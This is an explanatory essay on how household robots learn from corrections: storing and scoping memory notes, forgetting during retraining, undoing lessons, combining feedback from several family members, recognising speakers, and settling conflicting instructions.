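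Those four pieces of clothing also fit another rule, that dark shirts go in the closet and everything else in the drawer. The two rules disagree about black socks. The test had one correct answer per object and two examples for every drawer or shelf. Ana gives only one example, of what not to do, and she chose it because a pan was about to scorch the wood. Language models can't recover a reason she never gave, even though newer ones write better summaries than those of 2023.

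A narrow rule is also harder for the robot to apply, because the robot has to recognise the specific object. Wu and colleagues tested an image classifier on 222 pictures from the robot's camera. It was right 95.5% of the time when choosing among the broad categories in the rules, 70.7% among the names of the objects in that scenario, and 52.3% among the names of all the objects in the study. Today's classifiers are probably better at all three, but "the blue cup" will remain harder to recognise than "cups". A maker might widen the rule for that reason, but the robot would then put every cup in the house beside the kettle.

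### Keeping the lesson as a note

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, a system that turns spoken corrections into stored text. A language model classifies each correction as being about the plan, as in "you should open the drawer first", or a single movement, as in "move a little bit to the right". After the step, the model saves any information that could be useful again under the task's name. Before a new task, DROC retrieves entries from similar tasks and can compare pictures of the objects, so that the robot doesn't use a grip meant for a knob on a horizontal handle.

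In DROC, the scope depends on the type of lesson. The system reuses a grip for similar-looking objects in similar tasks, but it can retrieve a user's preferences for any task. In one test, the robot learned while putting scissors away that the user wanted stationery in the white drawer, and it was supposed to use this later when clearing a table. In the tests of preferences, new tasks needed 0.5 corrections on average, against 1 for a version that only reused saved plans. There were three trials per scenario, and in the separate tests of movements, three of the researchers gave the corrections. The same wide scope would be a poor default for "don't put that there", because if the software saves the remark as a preference, it can retrieve it in every later chore.

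The wording of a note can limit its scope. The energy-management agent in *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) stored notes such as "The user prefers the AC set to 21 degrees at bedtime", which limits the preference to bedtime. The agent also used its memory tools 15 times when the user's request hadn't mentioned memory, so a household can't assume that a robot stores something only when told to.

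Software also needs rules about what not to store. The instructions in *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with a user over a long time, forbid storing the premise of a question as a fact, so "is my shoe broken?" must not produce a note that the shoe is broken. Similarly, "Is that pan still hot?" should not produce a note that the pan is hot. *Trust Your Memory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a smart-home benchmark built from the anonymised logs of real users. Of its 389 test cases, 116 require adding or deleting a memory, and 53 require carrying out a request without changing the memory. The researchers, who work for the appliance maker Midea, report that their method raised the assistant's task completion rate by 1.34% in a month-long online test. Smart-home assistants control devices by command, so this result doesn't measure whether a robot would handle a pan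 correctly.

### Notes that go out of date

One of DROC's entries, "White shelf is full", was learned while shelving a book and meant for use with a DVD, but it stops being true once somebody takes a book out. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), which tested personal agents, attributes 16 of the 25 mistakes it analysed to outdated memories, such as a preference for non-fiction in someone who had moved on to novels. Adding the new fact is not always enough. According to *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an old memory can still influence an answer even when the agent recognises the newer one. *CarryOn* (2026), which tested a real robot after swapping the ingredients it had memorised, counts a memory as corrected only if the robot has both written the new location and removed the old one.

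Deleting everything old would cause other problems, because some routines come back. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, simulated households in which one resident fell ill for ten days, recovered and later fell ill again. During the illness, that person's things moved. For example, a glass went from the kitchen to a bedside table. Every day the robot had to find objects by looking in up to three rooms, and nobody told it about the illness.

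Some versions of the robot kept only written notes, which a language model revised each night. Over the first 31 days, these robots looked in the right room first 76% to 77% of the time. A simple program that listed every room where it had seen an object, newest first, reached 82.1%, and a language model that could read the full history of sightings reached 85.2%. Part of the simple program's lead came from updating its list immediately. When it updated only at night, it did no better than the best robot that used notes.

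The difference was larger when the illness returned. The simple program's success rate fell by 59 percentage points on the first day of the first illness, but by only 31 on the first day of the second. For one version that kept notes, the drops were 51 and 48 points. Only three simulated households went through a second illness, so the exact size of these drops is uncertain. The note-keeping versions may have adapted less well because their notes left out the cause of the changes. After the first illness, these notes had 426 entries placing an object in a room it had moved to during the illness. None mentioned that anyone had been ill, and most gave a time of day or "always". When the researchers told one version the cause, it correctly predicted where things would go, but in seven of eight runs a later revision removed the cause from the notes.

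The software makes this scope error by itself when it summarises its notes. If the grandmother has a cold and Ana says "leave her cup by the bed", a nightly summary may turn this into "blue cup: bedroom in the afternoon". The robot should keep the original remark and its date, which take up little space. In Wang and Srivastava's simulation, even the complete history of sightings came to less than 75 KB a day.

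### Changing the parameters instead

Lessons that can't be written down in a note, such as how to tilt a heavy pan without spilling the oil, have to be trained into the robot's parameters. But a neural network trained on new examples often gets worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the new examples show only pans, the robot may get worse at handling glasses.

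Karli and Fitzgerald measured this in a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model had already learned ten simulated tasks. For the five it did worst, they recorded an expert taking over when software predicted that the model needed help. They then trained the model further in several ways and tested it 50 times on each task.

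| Further training | Success on the five tasks with new recordings | Success on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| New recordings only | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| New recordings only, with much smaller changes to the parameters | 34.4% | 91.2% |
| New recordings plus old ones of the same five tasks | 42.8% | 83.6% |
| New recordings plus all the old ones | 49.2% | 95.6% |

Training only on the new recordings ruined performance even on the tasks they came from, probably because the recordings began after the robot had already run into difficulty and didn't show how to start the task. Recordings of Ana's takeovers would also leave out the start. Adding all the old recordings to the training prevented the damage, but a home robot can use them only if the maker stores them on the robot or trains it on a server.

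Training a model on robot movements can also weaken its language and vision. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that a model's score on a test of recognising objects in pictures fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training only on robot movements. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary picture questions did not prevent the decline. A robot can only use a note about a "blue cup" if some part of its software can still recognise blue cups.

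Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found almost no forgetting in similar models. Their models learned a series of simulated tasks by trial and error, with a reward for success, and became only 0.3 percentage points worse on the earlier tasks. When the researchers used imitation of recorded examples instead, the models became 78.7 points worse. Trial and error mostly strengthens movements the model already makes from time to time, whereas imitation can push it towards movements it would almost never have made.

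The models also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones:

parameters in use = original parameters + small trained addition

Without LoRA, the loss was 40.9 points even with trial and error. So forgetting depends heavily on the training method, and a maker can avoid much of it. But most of the data from a home is the riskier kind, because a takeover gives the robot an example to imitate. Trial and error needs many attempts and a reliable signal of success, and practising some tasks, such as cooking with hot oil, is dangerous. A note is therefore better for most household corrections, because it doesn't change the robot's other skills.

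### Undoing a stored preference

A week after the birthday party, the robot is still leaving raw chicken on the counter. To fix this, Ana needs to find the lesson that caused it. The app should list each lesson with its source, such as "Leave everything on the counter. From Ana, by voice, Saturday 18:40. Applies: every evening. Last used: yesterday." From this entry, she can see that the software heard her correctly and got only the duration wrong. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) lists tracking a memory's source among the abilities that agents may lack without current benchmarks revealing it.

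An expiry date would have prevented the problem. *HabitatAgent* (2026), a system that gives housing advice, discards its record of the recent conversation after 24 hours and permanently stores only information from answers that have passed several checks. A kitchen robot could likewise let any instruction without a stated duration lapse overnight unless somebody confirms or repeats it. The robot should ask before letting a rule about allergies or the child's safety lapse.

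Before Ana deletes the party note, the app should show her what will change. The software can plan the same evening twice, with and without the note, and list the differences: "The chicken goes in the fridge. The blue cup goes in the dishwasher." The second line shows her that the note was also keeping the grandmother's cup out of the dishwasher, so she can add a separate rule for the cup before deleting the note.

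Deleting the lesson then takes one tap, but the software also has to find any summaries that copied it. If it keeps the recording of that Saturday, it may read "leave everything on the counter" during the next nightly revision and write the same note again. One solution is to mark the lesson as withdrawn instead of erasing it. In a case study in *HabitusMem* (2026), a record marked as withdrawn helped an agent recognise three rewordings of a preference that the user had given up. The researchers argue that an agent that had deleted the record could not have recognised them, and that one that had kept it without the mark might have followed the old preference. The system's own designers chose this case to illustrate their method. A household should still be able to erase an entry completely, along with its recording, if the entry reveals something private.

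### Undoing a change to the parameters

If the lesson changed the robot's parameters, the software can't undo it simply by subtracting that change. Suppose each lesson moves a parameter halfway from its current value to the value that would suit that lesson best. The parameter starts at 0. A mistaken lesson about pans moves it halfway to 8, which is 4. A later, correct lesson about thin glasses then moves it halfway from 4 to 6, which is 5. Subtracting the mistaken lesson's change of 4 leaves 1. Without that lesson, though, the glasses lesson would have moved the parameter from 0 to 3, because the size of each change depends on where the parameter already is. A real policy has millions or billions of such parameters.

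The dependable method is to restore a copy of the robot's model saved before the mistake and retrain it on everything that came later except the bad lesson. The maker has to save copies regularly and keep the household's recordings, and some families will not want those kept. Without the recordings, restoring the copy also erases every later lesson, including the one about the glasses. Someone also has to know when the mistake happened, so a log of training runs should list the events used in each one.

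LoRA makes part of this easier because it keeps the original parameters, so removing the trained addition returns the robot to the state in which it arrived. But if one addition holds all the household's lessons, removing it erases them all. Hu and colleagues also tested a method that gives each task its own added parameters. In one set of tasks, it succeeded in 79.6% of attempts, compared with 81.2% for training one shared addition. There was no forgetting, but the tasks could not benefit from one another. A maker could use this method to let Ana reset how the robot handles pans without changing how it handles glasses. She would still lose every good lesson about pans, and the reset would not remove anything from the fleet model.

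A preview is less reliable here than for a note. The software can run the old and new copies through the same simulated chores and show where they behave differently, but it can't list every situation where they would differ. After a reset, the robot should do its first few rounds of the affected chores slowly, with someone in the kitchen and no hot pans.

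## Learning from several people without knowing who spoke

Ana can find and delete her own lesson only if the robot's software recorded that it came from her. Often the software can't identify the person, because anyone could have tapped thumbs-up on a shared tablet or pushed the robot from behind. The simplest design puts everyone's feedback into one record and trains on it as if one person had given it all. The robot then learns a single set of preferences, which depends on how the software combines the feedback and may not match those of anyone in the household.

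### Whoever comments most

Suppose the robot has started to line up the family's shoes beside the front door. Ana likes this and says so 12 times a week, while Ben objects 3 times. If an approval counts as +1 and an objection as −1, the results are:

pooled average: (12 − 3) ÷ 15 = +0.6

one voice each for Ana and Ben: (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0

If the software averages all the comments together, the robot keeps lining up the shoes. But Ana may not like the habit any more than Ben dislikes it. Her comments may outnumber his because she is at home more and passes the door more often. Weighting Ana and Ben equally would reveal that they disagree, but the software can do that only if it knows who made each comment.

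One morning the grandmother trips over the shoes, grabs the coat rack and says nothing. The habit harms her more than anyone, but both averages leave her out. If somebody had asked her and she had objected, counting each person equally would have given an average of −0.33. Reweighting comments can't include someone who makes none, so the robot has to ask her. It should also treat any stumble its cameras detect as a safety problem, however much praise the habit has received.

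An early chat program had the same kind of imbalance among its teachers. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a program that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users or staying silent, and anyone could reward or punish it. Between May and October 2000, 254 users gave feedback on 3,171 occasions. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one, whom the researchers call M, gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total.

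The researchers had expected a few people to dominate, so they had Cobot learn separate values for each user and mix the policies of whoever was present. For M, it learned to start a word game called a roll call with 99% probability. It shifted strongly towards M's preferences when M arrived and returned to a more even mixture when M left. For most other users it learned almost no preference, largely because they had given it too little feedback.

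Cobot's users were logged in, so each reward could be traced to a particular user. Its remarks also did no lasting harm to people who arrived later, whereas a household robot's actions can still affect them. If the robot lines up the shoes because Ana is in the hall, they will still be lined up when she has gone out and the grandmother comes downstairs.

Isbell and colleagues also found that people, even M, gave Cobot less feedback as it learned. When feedback is pooled, this gives more weight to people who are still unhappy. If Ana gets used to the tidy shoes and her approvals drop to 2 a week, the average becomes (2 − 3) ÷ 5 = −0.2. The robot stops lining up the shoes, although neither Ana nor Ben has changed their mind.

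### An average that suits nobody

The plates are in a tall dresser with many narrow shelves. The grandmother needs them at 100 cm because she can't raise her arms far, and Ana wants them at 180 cm, out of the child's reach. Both move the plates equally often, and the software looks for the height with the smallest average squared distance from their corrections. At either 100 cm or 180 cm, the squared distances are 0 and 6,400, which average 3,200. At 140 cm, both are 1,600, so the average is half as large. The software therefore chooses 140 cm, though the grandmother can't reach it and the child can by climbing on a chair.

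If the software instead learns from comparisons, asking both women to choose between each pair of heights, every pair ends in a tie. The learned reward is then the same for every height, so the robot might put the plates anywhere.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports similar failures in simulation. In a maze where users wanted the robot to go to different places, a single reward averaged their goals and the robot went to the wrong place. When a robot arm had to put a box in one of two places, the policies trained on a single reward chose between them at random. If one group of users was larger, the single reward reflected only that group's preferences.

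### An accidental vote

Suppose two relatives are staying, and five people compare three ways of clearing the table. The robot can take each plate as soon as its owner finishes (A), wait until everyone has finished (B), or leave everything until morning (C). Three people want the table clear as early as possible and rank A over B over C. The other two hate it when plates disappear while people are still eating, and rank B over C over A. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third:

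A: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6

B: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7

C: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

B wins, although three of the five people prefer A to B. Three also prefer A to C, so A would win a direct vote against either.

The household never agreed to use this rule, and the robot's maker may not know that the software follows it. The reward-learning step of RLHF usually adjusts each option's score until this formula fits the comparisons:

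probability of preferring A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

The formula assumes that everyone shares the same scores and that disagreement is only noise. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) examine what happens when that is false. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who answered or what day it was. They prove that with hidden context, the learned scores rank the options by Borda count, which is how often each option beats another on average. Here A beats B and C 60% of the time each, so its average is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 0.7. C's average is 0.2.

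B may well be the best choice, because everyone ranks it first or second. But it wins only because the comparisons include C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would have won by three votes to two. A maker can therefore change when the robot clears the table by adding an unpopular option to the list.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can also reward people for misreporting their preferences. If two of the three people who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, the points become 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, so A wins.

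Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose four people compare leaving the shoes by the door with putting them in a cupboard. The door is better by 1 for Ana, the child and a visiting aunt, but worse by 10 for the grandmother. The door wins three of the four comparisons, although its average value relative to the cupboard is (1 + 1 + 1 − 10) ÷ 4 = −1.75. In a similar example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave out information that the poorer students badly need.

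The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. Numerical ratings do show how strongly people feel, and a model fitted to them by least squares learns the average value. But then someone who gives −10 for every small annoyance has more influence than someone who rarely goes below −2.

The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, which a household won't provide. A home robot that learns from comparisons will therefore follow the Borda rule only roughly. One that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is more likely to have the volume problem.

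### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the software learns a distribution of scores for each option. Suppose Ana gives the robot's habit with the shoes +1 and Ben gives it −1, while both give 0 to how it hangs up coats. A single score would be 0 for both habits. A distribution shows that people disagree about the shoes and that nobody cares about the coats. The software can learn this without knowing who gave which answer.

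One version learns an average and a variance for each option. The researchers then calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from the options themselves and how much from hidden context:

r² = variance between options ÷ (variance between options + average variance within options)

If the shoes have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a second habit that both people like has an average of 1 and a variance of 0, then r² is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.5), or about 0.33. The other two thirds of the variation comes from something that isn't in the record.

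The researchers tested this on two sets of ratings of chatbot answers, one judging how helpful the answers were and the other how harmless. The r² was 0.89 and 0.77 for the separate sets, but 0.53 for the two combined. A maker could watch for a similar drop in a home's record, though it would not show whether a second person had given feedback or the same person had judged by a different standard.

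The software can also be cautious by judging each option by the low end of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward trained on the combined ratings scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. For one distributional version, the rate was 32.1% when it used the average score and 13.4% when it used the low end. The distributional version was 66.2% accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary reward.

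In a home, this caution would stop the robot from lining up the shoes, because Ben dislikes it, and would give anyone who objects something close to a veto. It doesn't help with the plates, because a cautious robot would also choose 140 cm. At that height, both women are 40 cm away from the height they want, while at 100 or 180 cm one of them is 80 cm away.

### A variable for each person

Poddar and colleagues make the reward depend on the person. Their software takes a few comparisons from one person and condenses them into a latent variable, a short list of numbers called z that describes what this person likes. For the plates, z could be a single number, the preferred height:

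reward = −|height − z|

With z at 100 for the grandmother and 180 for Ana, a height of 140 cm scores −40 for both, while each person's own shelf scores 0 for her. Now that the software has identified two different preferences, the robot can keep two plates at 100 cm and the rest at 180 cm. Averaging the preferences could not have produced this arrangement, because an average would give only one height.

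In the simulations, this method did better than a single reward at putting a bowl in one of five places and at tidying a kitchen for users who sorted things by function or by material. The method can also choose questions that help the robot tell users apart. Asking whether the plates should go on a high or a low shelf distinguishes the grandmother from Ana, but asking whether they should go on a shelf or on the floor doesn't. When questions were chosen this way, the robot performed as well with half as many.

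The method doesn't need anyone's name, but it needs several comparisons known to come from the same person. If a batch mixes answers from Ana and the grandmother, z describes somebody in between, and the plates may end up at 140 cm again.

The variable can also stop having any effect. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested the method on text answers with four types of simulated user. In every setting tested, the reward model ignored the variable and used one shared reward for all users. It predicted about 57% of choices correctly, the same as a model with no variable. Kim and Kim think one cause is that the model can fit the data well enough from the answers alone.

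They also offer a way to detect the fault. The developer reverses all of one person's choices to create an imaginary opposite, then checks whether the variable changes. If the variable stays the same, it contains nothing about that person. Kim and Kim trained their own version to give opposite people opposite variables, and it reached about 62%, a modest gain over the 50% expected from guessing. With two types of user, the gain was only about one percentage point. A household could therefore see separate profiles for Ana and Ben in the app while the robot treats them alike. The maker should run the reversal test before promising that the robot will adapt to each person.

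### Corrections that pull back and forth

With a single record, the robot's behaviour may change every day. Suppose the robot starts with the plates at 140 cm, and each correction moves its target halfway to the height that the person wants. Ana moves the plates up in the evening, and the target rises to 160 cm. The grandmother takes them down at breakfast, and it falls to 130. Their next corrections move it to 155 and then 127.5, and it eventually alternates between about 153 and 127 cm. Each woman thinks the robot has forgotten what she taught it the day before, because neither has seen the other correct it.

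A lower learning rate hides the disagreement. If each correction moves the target a tenth of the way, the target swings between about 142 and 138 cm, so the robot settles near an average that suits nobody. If Ana corrects it three times for every correction from the grandmother, the target stays near 160 cm.

In the maker's log, such swings look the same as those from the twisted mug, where the reward lacked a feature for what Ana was teaching. To tell the causes apart, the maker can sort the corrections by who was in the room. If Ana's corrections all point up and the grandmother's all point down, they want different things. If Ana's corrections go both ways, a missing feature is more likely.

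### Recognising who spoke

Speaker recognition software turns a short recording into a list of numbers and compares it with a stored profile of each person. If the best match scores above a threshold, the software accepts that match. Otherwise, it treats the speaker as a guest. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the software accepts the wrong person as often as it fails to recognise the right one.

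In *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets* (2021), Tan, Yang and colleagues at Amazon Alexa AI built simulated households from two-second clips. The equal error rate rose from 2.66% with two people to 4.86% with seven, and from 3.32% to 7.87% when everyone had a similar voice. Adding a small model for each household cut the rate for four similar voices from 4.41% to 1.65%.

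Real families are likely to be closer to the harder case. *Kinship Verification Using Voice* (2026) notes that software can confuse close relatives, especially siblings of the same gender, and that averages over millions of comparisons don't show this. Software can also mistake guests for members of the household. *HyVox* (2026), a low-power system, picked the right person 96.6% of the time among eight household members. But with a threshold set for two people, it accepted 32.1% of guests as members when the household had 20 members. Most homes have far fewer, but the result is a reason to reset the threshold whenever someone joins the household.

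Children are harder to recognise. In *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification*, Zheng, Shetty and colleagues (2025) tested software that decides whether two recordings come from the same person. The table gives the equal error rates for three of their systems.

| System | Kindergarten | Grade 10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on adults | 30.65% | 6.15% | 0.80% |
| Then trained further on children | 8.90% | 3.20% | 7.01% |
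| Both systems combined | 8.90% | 4.00% | 1.89% |

The children's tests compared children of the same age, so the 30.65% applies when Ana and Ben's child has a friend of that age over. Telling the child from the grandmother should be much easier. The software that combined the two systems first classified each speaker as a child or an adult, and it got 99.6% of the children's clips and 95.0% of the adults' clips right. The children's and adults' clips came from different collections, though, so the software may have relied partly on differences between the recordings. If a robot gave less weight to children's praise to stop them from training it for fun, a similar error rate would make it also discount about one adult comment in 20.

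A camera can help identify who is correcting the robot, and it may be the only way when someone pushes the robot without speaking. *Child Face Recognition at Scale* (2023) reported an equal error rate of about 0.5% for children aged four to seven and at most 0.16% for adults, but the faces were computer-generated, and people in a kitchen are often bending over or standing behind the robot. Most face recognition software also can't reliably tell identical twins apart. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (2026) reports that most programs in a US government test accepted one twin as the other at least 98% of the time, at a threshold where they would confuse unrelated people once in 10,000 comparisons.

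Children's profiles also go out of date. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (Singh, 2024) reports that accuracy fell to 87.24% when the first photograph was six years old and to 71.32% after eight years. Children's voices change too, so a maker should ask the family to renew a child's profile regularly, perhaps every birthday.

### When the software gets the name wrong

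Even at an error rate of 4%, most of the damage falls on people who say little. Suppose Ana makes 50 comments a week and the grandmother makes one. If the software credits 4% of Ana's comments to the grandmother, her profile receives two comments from Ana for every one of her own. The robot then moves the plates up to 180 cm based on her profile, and the list of lessons in the app includes wishes she never expressed.

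The mistake can also become more frequent if the recogniser keeps learning from its own guesses. Once it has added a few of Ana's recordings to the grandmother's voice profile, it is more likely to confuse the two again. To limit such errors, Tan and colleagues trained on everyday recordings only if the best match scored high and was also well ahead of the second best. The robot could apply the same rule to corrections. If a voice matches Ana and the grandmother almost equally well, the robot would do what the speaker asked this time but not add the lesson to either person's profile.

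This rule discards the most feedback from the people the software recognises least well. Two sisters with similar voices would teach the robot less than their father, and a young child might teach it almost nothing. The maker should therefore estimate how many of each person's comments the rule discards, and ask the people most affected for feedback directly.

The robot can ask "Who was that?" only about lessons on which people are already known to differ. It can combine this with a question it needs to ask anyway, such as "Is the low shelf for you, or for everyone?" Feedback from a personal phone is already linked to its owner's name, but someone else, such as a child, may have borrowed the phone.

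A household that doesn't want voice or face profiles can still have separate records for each person. *Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (2022) tests software that groups similar voices without anyone registering. The robot would know only that the speaker labelled "voice 2" wants the plates low, which is enough for Poddar and colleagues' method. But it still has to store something about how each person sounds, and it may mistake Ana for a different speaker when she has a cold.

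Separate records also start empty, as they did for most of Cobot's users. A new profile could begin with the household's average, counting each person once, and move away from it as that person comments. If the average for the shoes is 0 and the software counts that average as five comments, Ben's three objections bring his score to (5 × 0 − 3) ÷ 8, or about −0.38. After 20 objections, it would be −0.8. The grandmother's score would stay at 0 until somebody asked her about the shoes.

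Even when a robot knows what each person wants, it still has to choose whose wish to follow if it can't satisfy everyone. Systems such as the one in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) try to make this choice. Some remarks should get the same response whoever makes them. When somebody shouts "stop", for example, the robot should stop before it works out who spoke.

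## Contradictory instructions: whose word the robot follows

Ana seals the joint between the kitchen counter and the wall one afternoon. The sealant will stay wet until nine, so she tells the robot to keep the counter clear and goes out. At six Ben, who doesn't know about the sealant, comes home and tells the robot to "put the groceries on the counter". The robot has recognised both voices and understood both instructions, but it can't obey both. Lee, Choi and Mutlu (2025) introduce the problem with almost the same case in *MAP*. They suggest that the robot should recall the earlier request, look for an arrangement that suits everyone, explain why it changed the plan and accept new instructions.

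### Telling Ben about the sealant

Ana and Ben have a conflict of information. Ben wants to put the bags down, and he would probably choose the table himself if he knew about the sealant. The robot can resolve this by saying, "Ana sealed the counter and it's wet until nine. Shall I use the table?" If Ben says yes, the robot needs no rule about whose instruction to follow. If he says, "I need the table for work, and the sealant will survive", he and Ana have a conflict of preference. They would still want different things if both knew all the facts, so the robot needs a rule.

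The robot can find out which kind of conflict it has by telling each person what the other knows and asking whether the request still stands. To do this, it needs each person's reason. If Ana said only "keep the counter clear", the robot can tell Ben only that Ana doesn't want the bags there, which sounds like taking her side. So the software should store the reason with the instruction. If Ana doesn't give one, the robot can ask "Why, and until when?" while she is still in the kitchen.

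Ana may be missing information too. If a plumber has emptied the cupboard under the sink onto the table, for example, the robot should message her about it. Some reasons are private, though. If Ana wants the hall cupboard kept shut because Ben's birthday present is inside, the robot has to keep the reason from him and offer him another place for his coat.

Until somebody answers, the robot should choose the action that is easiest to undo. Moving bags off the table takes it a minute, but if one slides into the wet sealant, Ana will need an hour to scrape out the joint and reseal it.

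### Rules for a real disagreement

Suppose Ben has heard about the sealant and still wants the bags on the counter. The simplest rule is for the robot to obey whoever spoke last. This works well when Ana changes her own mind, since her newer instruction normally should replace her older one. When two people disagree, though, the outcome depends on timing. The robot puts the bags on the counter because Ben spoke at six and Ana spoke at three, and if Ana rings at ten past six to repeat her instruction, it picks them up again.

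A fixed order of rank is more predictable. If the household ranks Ana above Ben, the sealant survives, but if Ben had sealed the counter and Ana had brought the shopping, the same rule would have ruined his work. Rank also means that the same people keep losing. In interviews about AI assistants at home for *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025), one adult complained that when everyone asked at once, "it always answers my wife first". An arbitrary order has the same fault. In one of Lee and colleagues' scenarios, a robot in a care home settles conflicts in alphabetical order of the residents' names, which would always put Ana ahead of Ben.

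Following the owner's instructions works better in many of these cases. The grandmother decides about her cup, and Ben decides about his desk. But the counter belongs to everyone. In shared places, the robot could follow whoever has a job in progress there, so Ana would decide about the counter until the sealant is dry. Her control needs a time limit, because under the same rule someone doing a jigsaw could otherwise reserve the kitchen table for a month.

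Some limits should apply no matter who gives the order, such as the one against carrying hot oil past the child's chair. They don't settle this case, because wet sealant is a nuisance rather than a danger. If the maker extended the safety limits to cover every nuisance, the robot would refuse many reasonable requests. Limits can also create new hazards. If the robot isn't allowed to use the counter or the table, it might leave the bags on the floor, where the grandmother could trip over them.

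The robot could also follow the person who would lose most if ignored. If Ana would need an hour to redo the joint and Ben two minutes to clear the table, it follows Ana. This is probably closest to what a considerate person would do. But the robot has to estimate the losses, mostly from what people tell it, and anyone who knows how it decides has a reason to exaggerate. It also has to count losses to people who haven't spoken, such as the grandmother, who would have to eat at a table covered in shopping.

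Taking turns needs no estimates, and the children in a workshop run by Chandra and Navneet particularly wanted it. It works for disagreements that keep coming up and matter about equally to everyone, such as whose music plays while the robot cleans. It doesn't work for the sealant, where following Ben's instruction because it's his turn would spoil an hour's work.

Voting ignores how much people care, and two adults who disagree will always tie. If everyone votes, the other three can outvote the grandmother about her own cup every evening. Asking everyone until they agree avoids that, but the ice cream melts while the robot waits for Ana to look at her phone, so this method suits standing rules better than single errands.

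No single rule works for all of these cases, so the robot should try several in order. It would first apply the safety limits, then tell each person any relevant facts they don't know, and then look for a place both can accept. If they still disagree, it would follow whoever owns the object or has a job in progress there, unless the other person would lose far more. The household can settle recurring disputes by taking turns or agreeing on a rule. If Ben needs the table, the robot would put his bags on two chairs and tell him why.

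### Children, guests, carers and a controlling partner

The robot should treat a child's orders differently from information the child gives it. If a child says "Put my bricks on the counter", the robot can wait until an adult agrees, but if the child says "the counter's sticky", it should check the counter before putting anything down. Children also need some say in what the family does together. One child told Chandra and Navneet that the family had wanted to plan a film night, but the assistant "only listened to my dad".

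When a visiting aunt's instructions conflict with the household's, it is usually because she doesn't know the rules of the house. The robot can follow her on small matters, such as where her coat goes, as long as her instructions lapse when she leaves and don't change any standing rule. She can still tell the robot to keep away from her.

Deciding whom the robot should follow is harder when one of the instructions comes from a carer. Suppose a carer visits the grandmother every morning and tells the robot not to make her tea after six, because she gets up at night and might fall. At eight that evening, the grandmother asks for tea. The carer may know more about falls, but an adult who understands the risk may decide to take it. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* acknowledges that giving more weight to a carer's health arguments could improve decisions but could also systematically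 favour carers at the expense of the older person's autonomy. The grandmother and the carer could agree in advance which matters the carer decides, such as the times for medicines. On other matters, including tea, the robot would tell the grandmother about the carer's worry and then do as she asks.

All of this assumes that the people in a home mean each other well. Where one adult controls another, a robot that follows rank can help them do it. The top rank may well go to whoever bought the robot and set up the account, and each order can look ordinary, such as "lock the front door", "put the phone on the top shelf" or "tell me who came round". If the robot obeys the latest speaker instead, the person who keeps insisting gets their way. Asking everyone doesn't help either, because the controlled adult may be afraid to disagree.

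A maker can't reliably detect such a relationship, but it can rule out certain orders for everybody. No adult should be able to use the robot to keep another adult from leaving, to withhold food, medicine or a phone from them, or to spy on them. A feature meant to make the robot fairer can also be misused. The adult who complained about always coming second wanted a log of whom the assistant helped first, but a controlling partner could use it to see when the other person was in the kitchen and what they asked for. It would be safer to show each person their own requests and only monthly totals for everyone else.

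### Gaming a vote

After the sealant has dried, the household still has to decide where the groceries go every week. Ana, Ben and the grandmother each vote for the counter, the table or the bench in the hall. The place with the most votes wins, and the robot draws lots if there is a tie. The counter is worth 0.5 to Ben, the table 0.4 and the bench 0.1. He expects Ana to vote for the table and the grandmother for the bench. On average, his two sensible votes would bring him:

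voting for the counter: (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.33

voting for the table: 0.4

An honest vote leads to a three-way tie, so Ben does better by voting for the table. The robot then wrongly learns that he prefers the table.

A different voting rule would only change when someone can gain by lying. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies a theorem that Gibbard proved in 1973 to robots that learn from several people. Under any rule that leaves nothing to chance and lets any of three or more options win, either one person decides everything or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting. With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie, but whoever chooses the two options has a lot of power. The household can also draw one person's name at random and do what that person wants, in which case nobody gains by lying because a false answer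 can only hurt the person who gives it. Over many weeks this resembles taking turns, and it is just as unsuitable for wet sealant.

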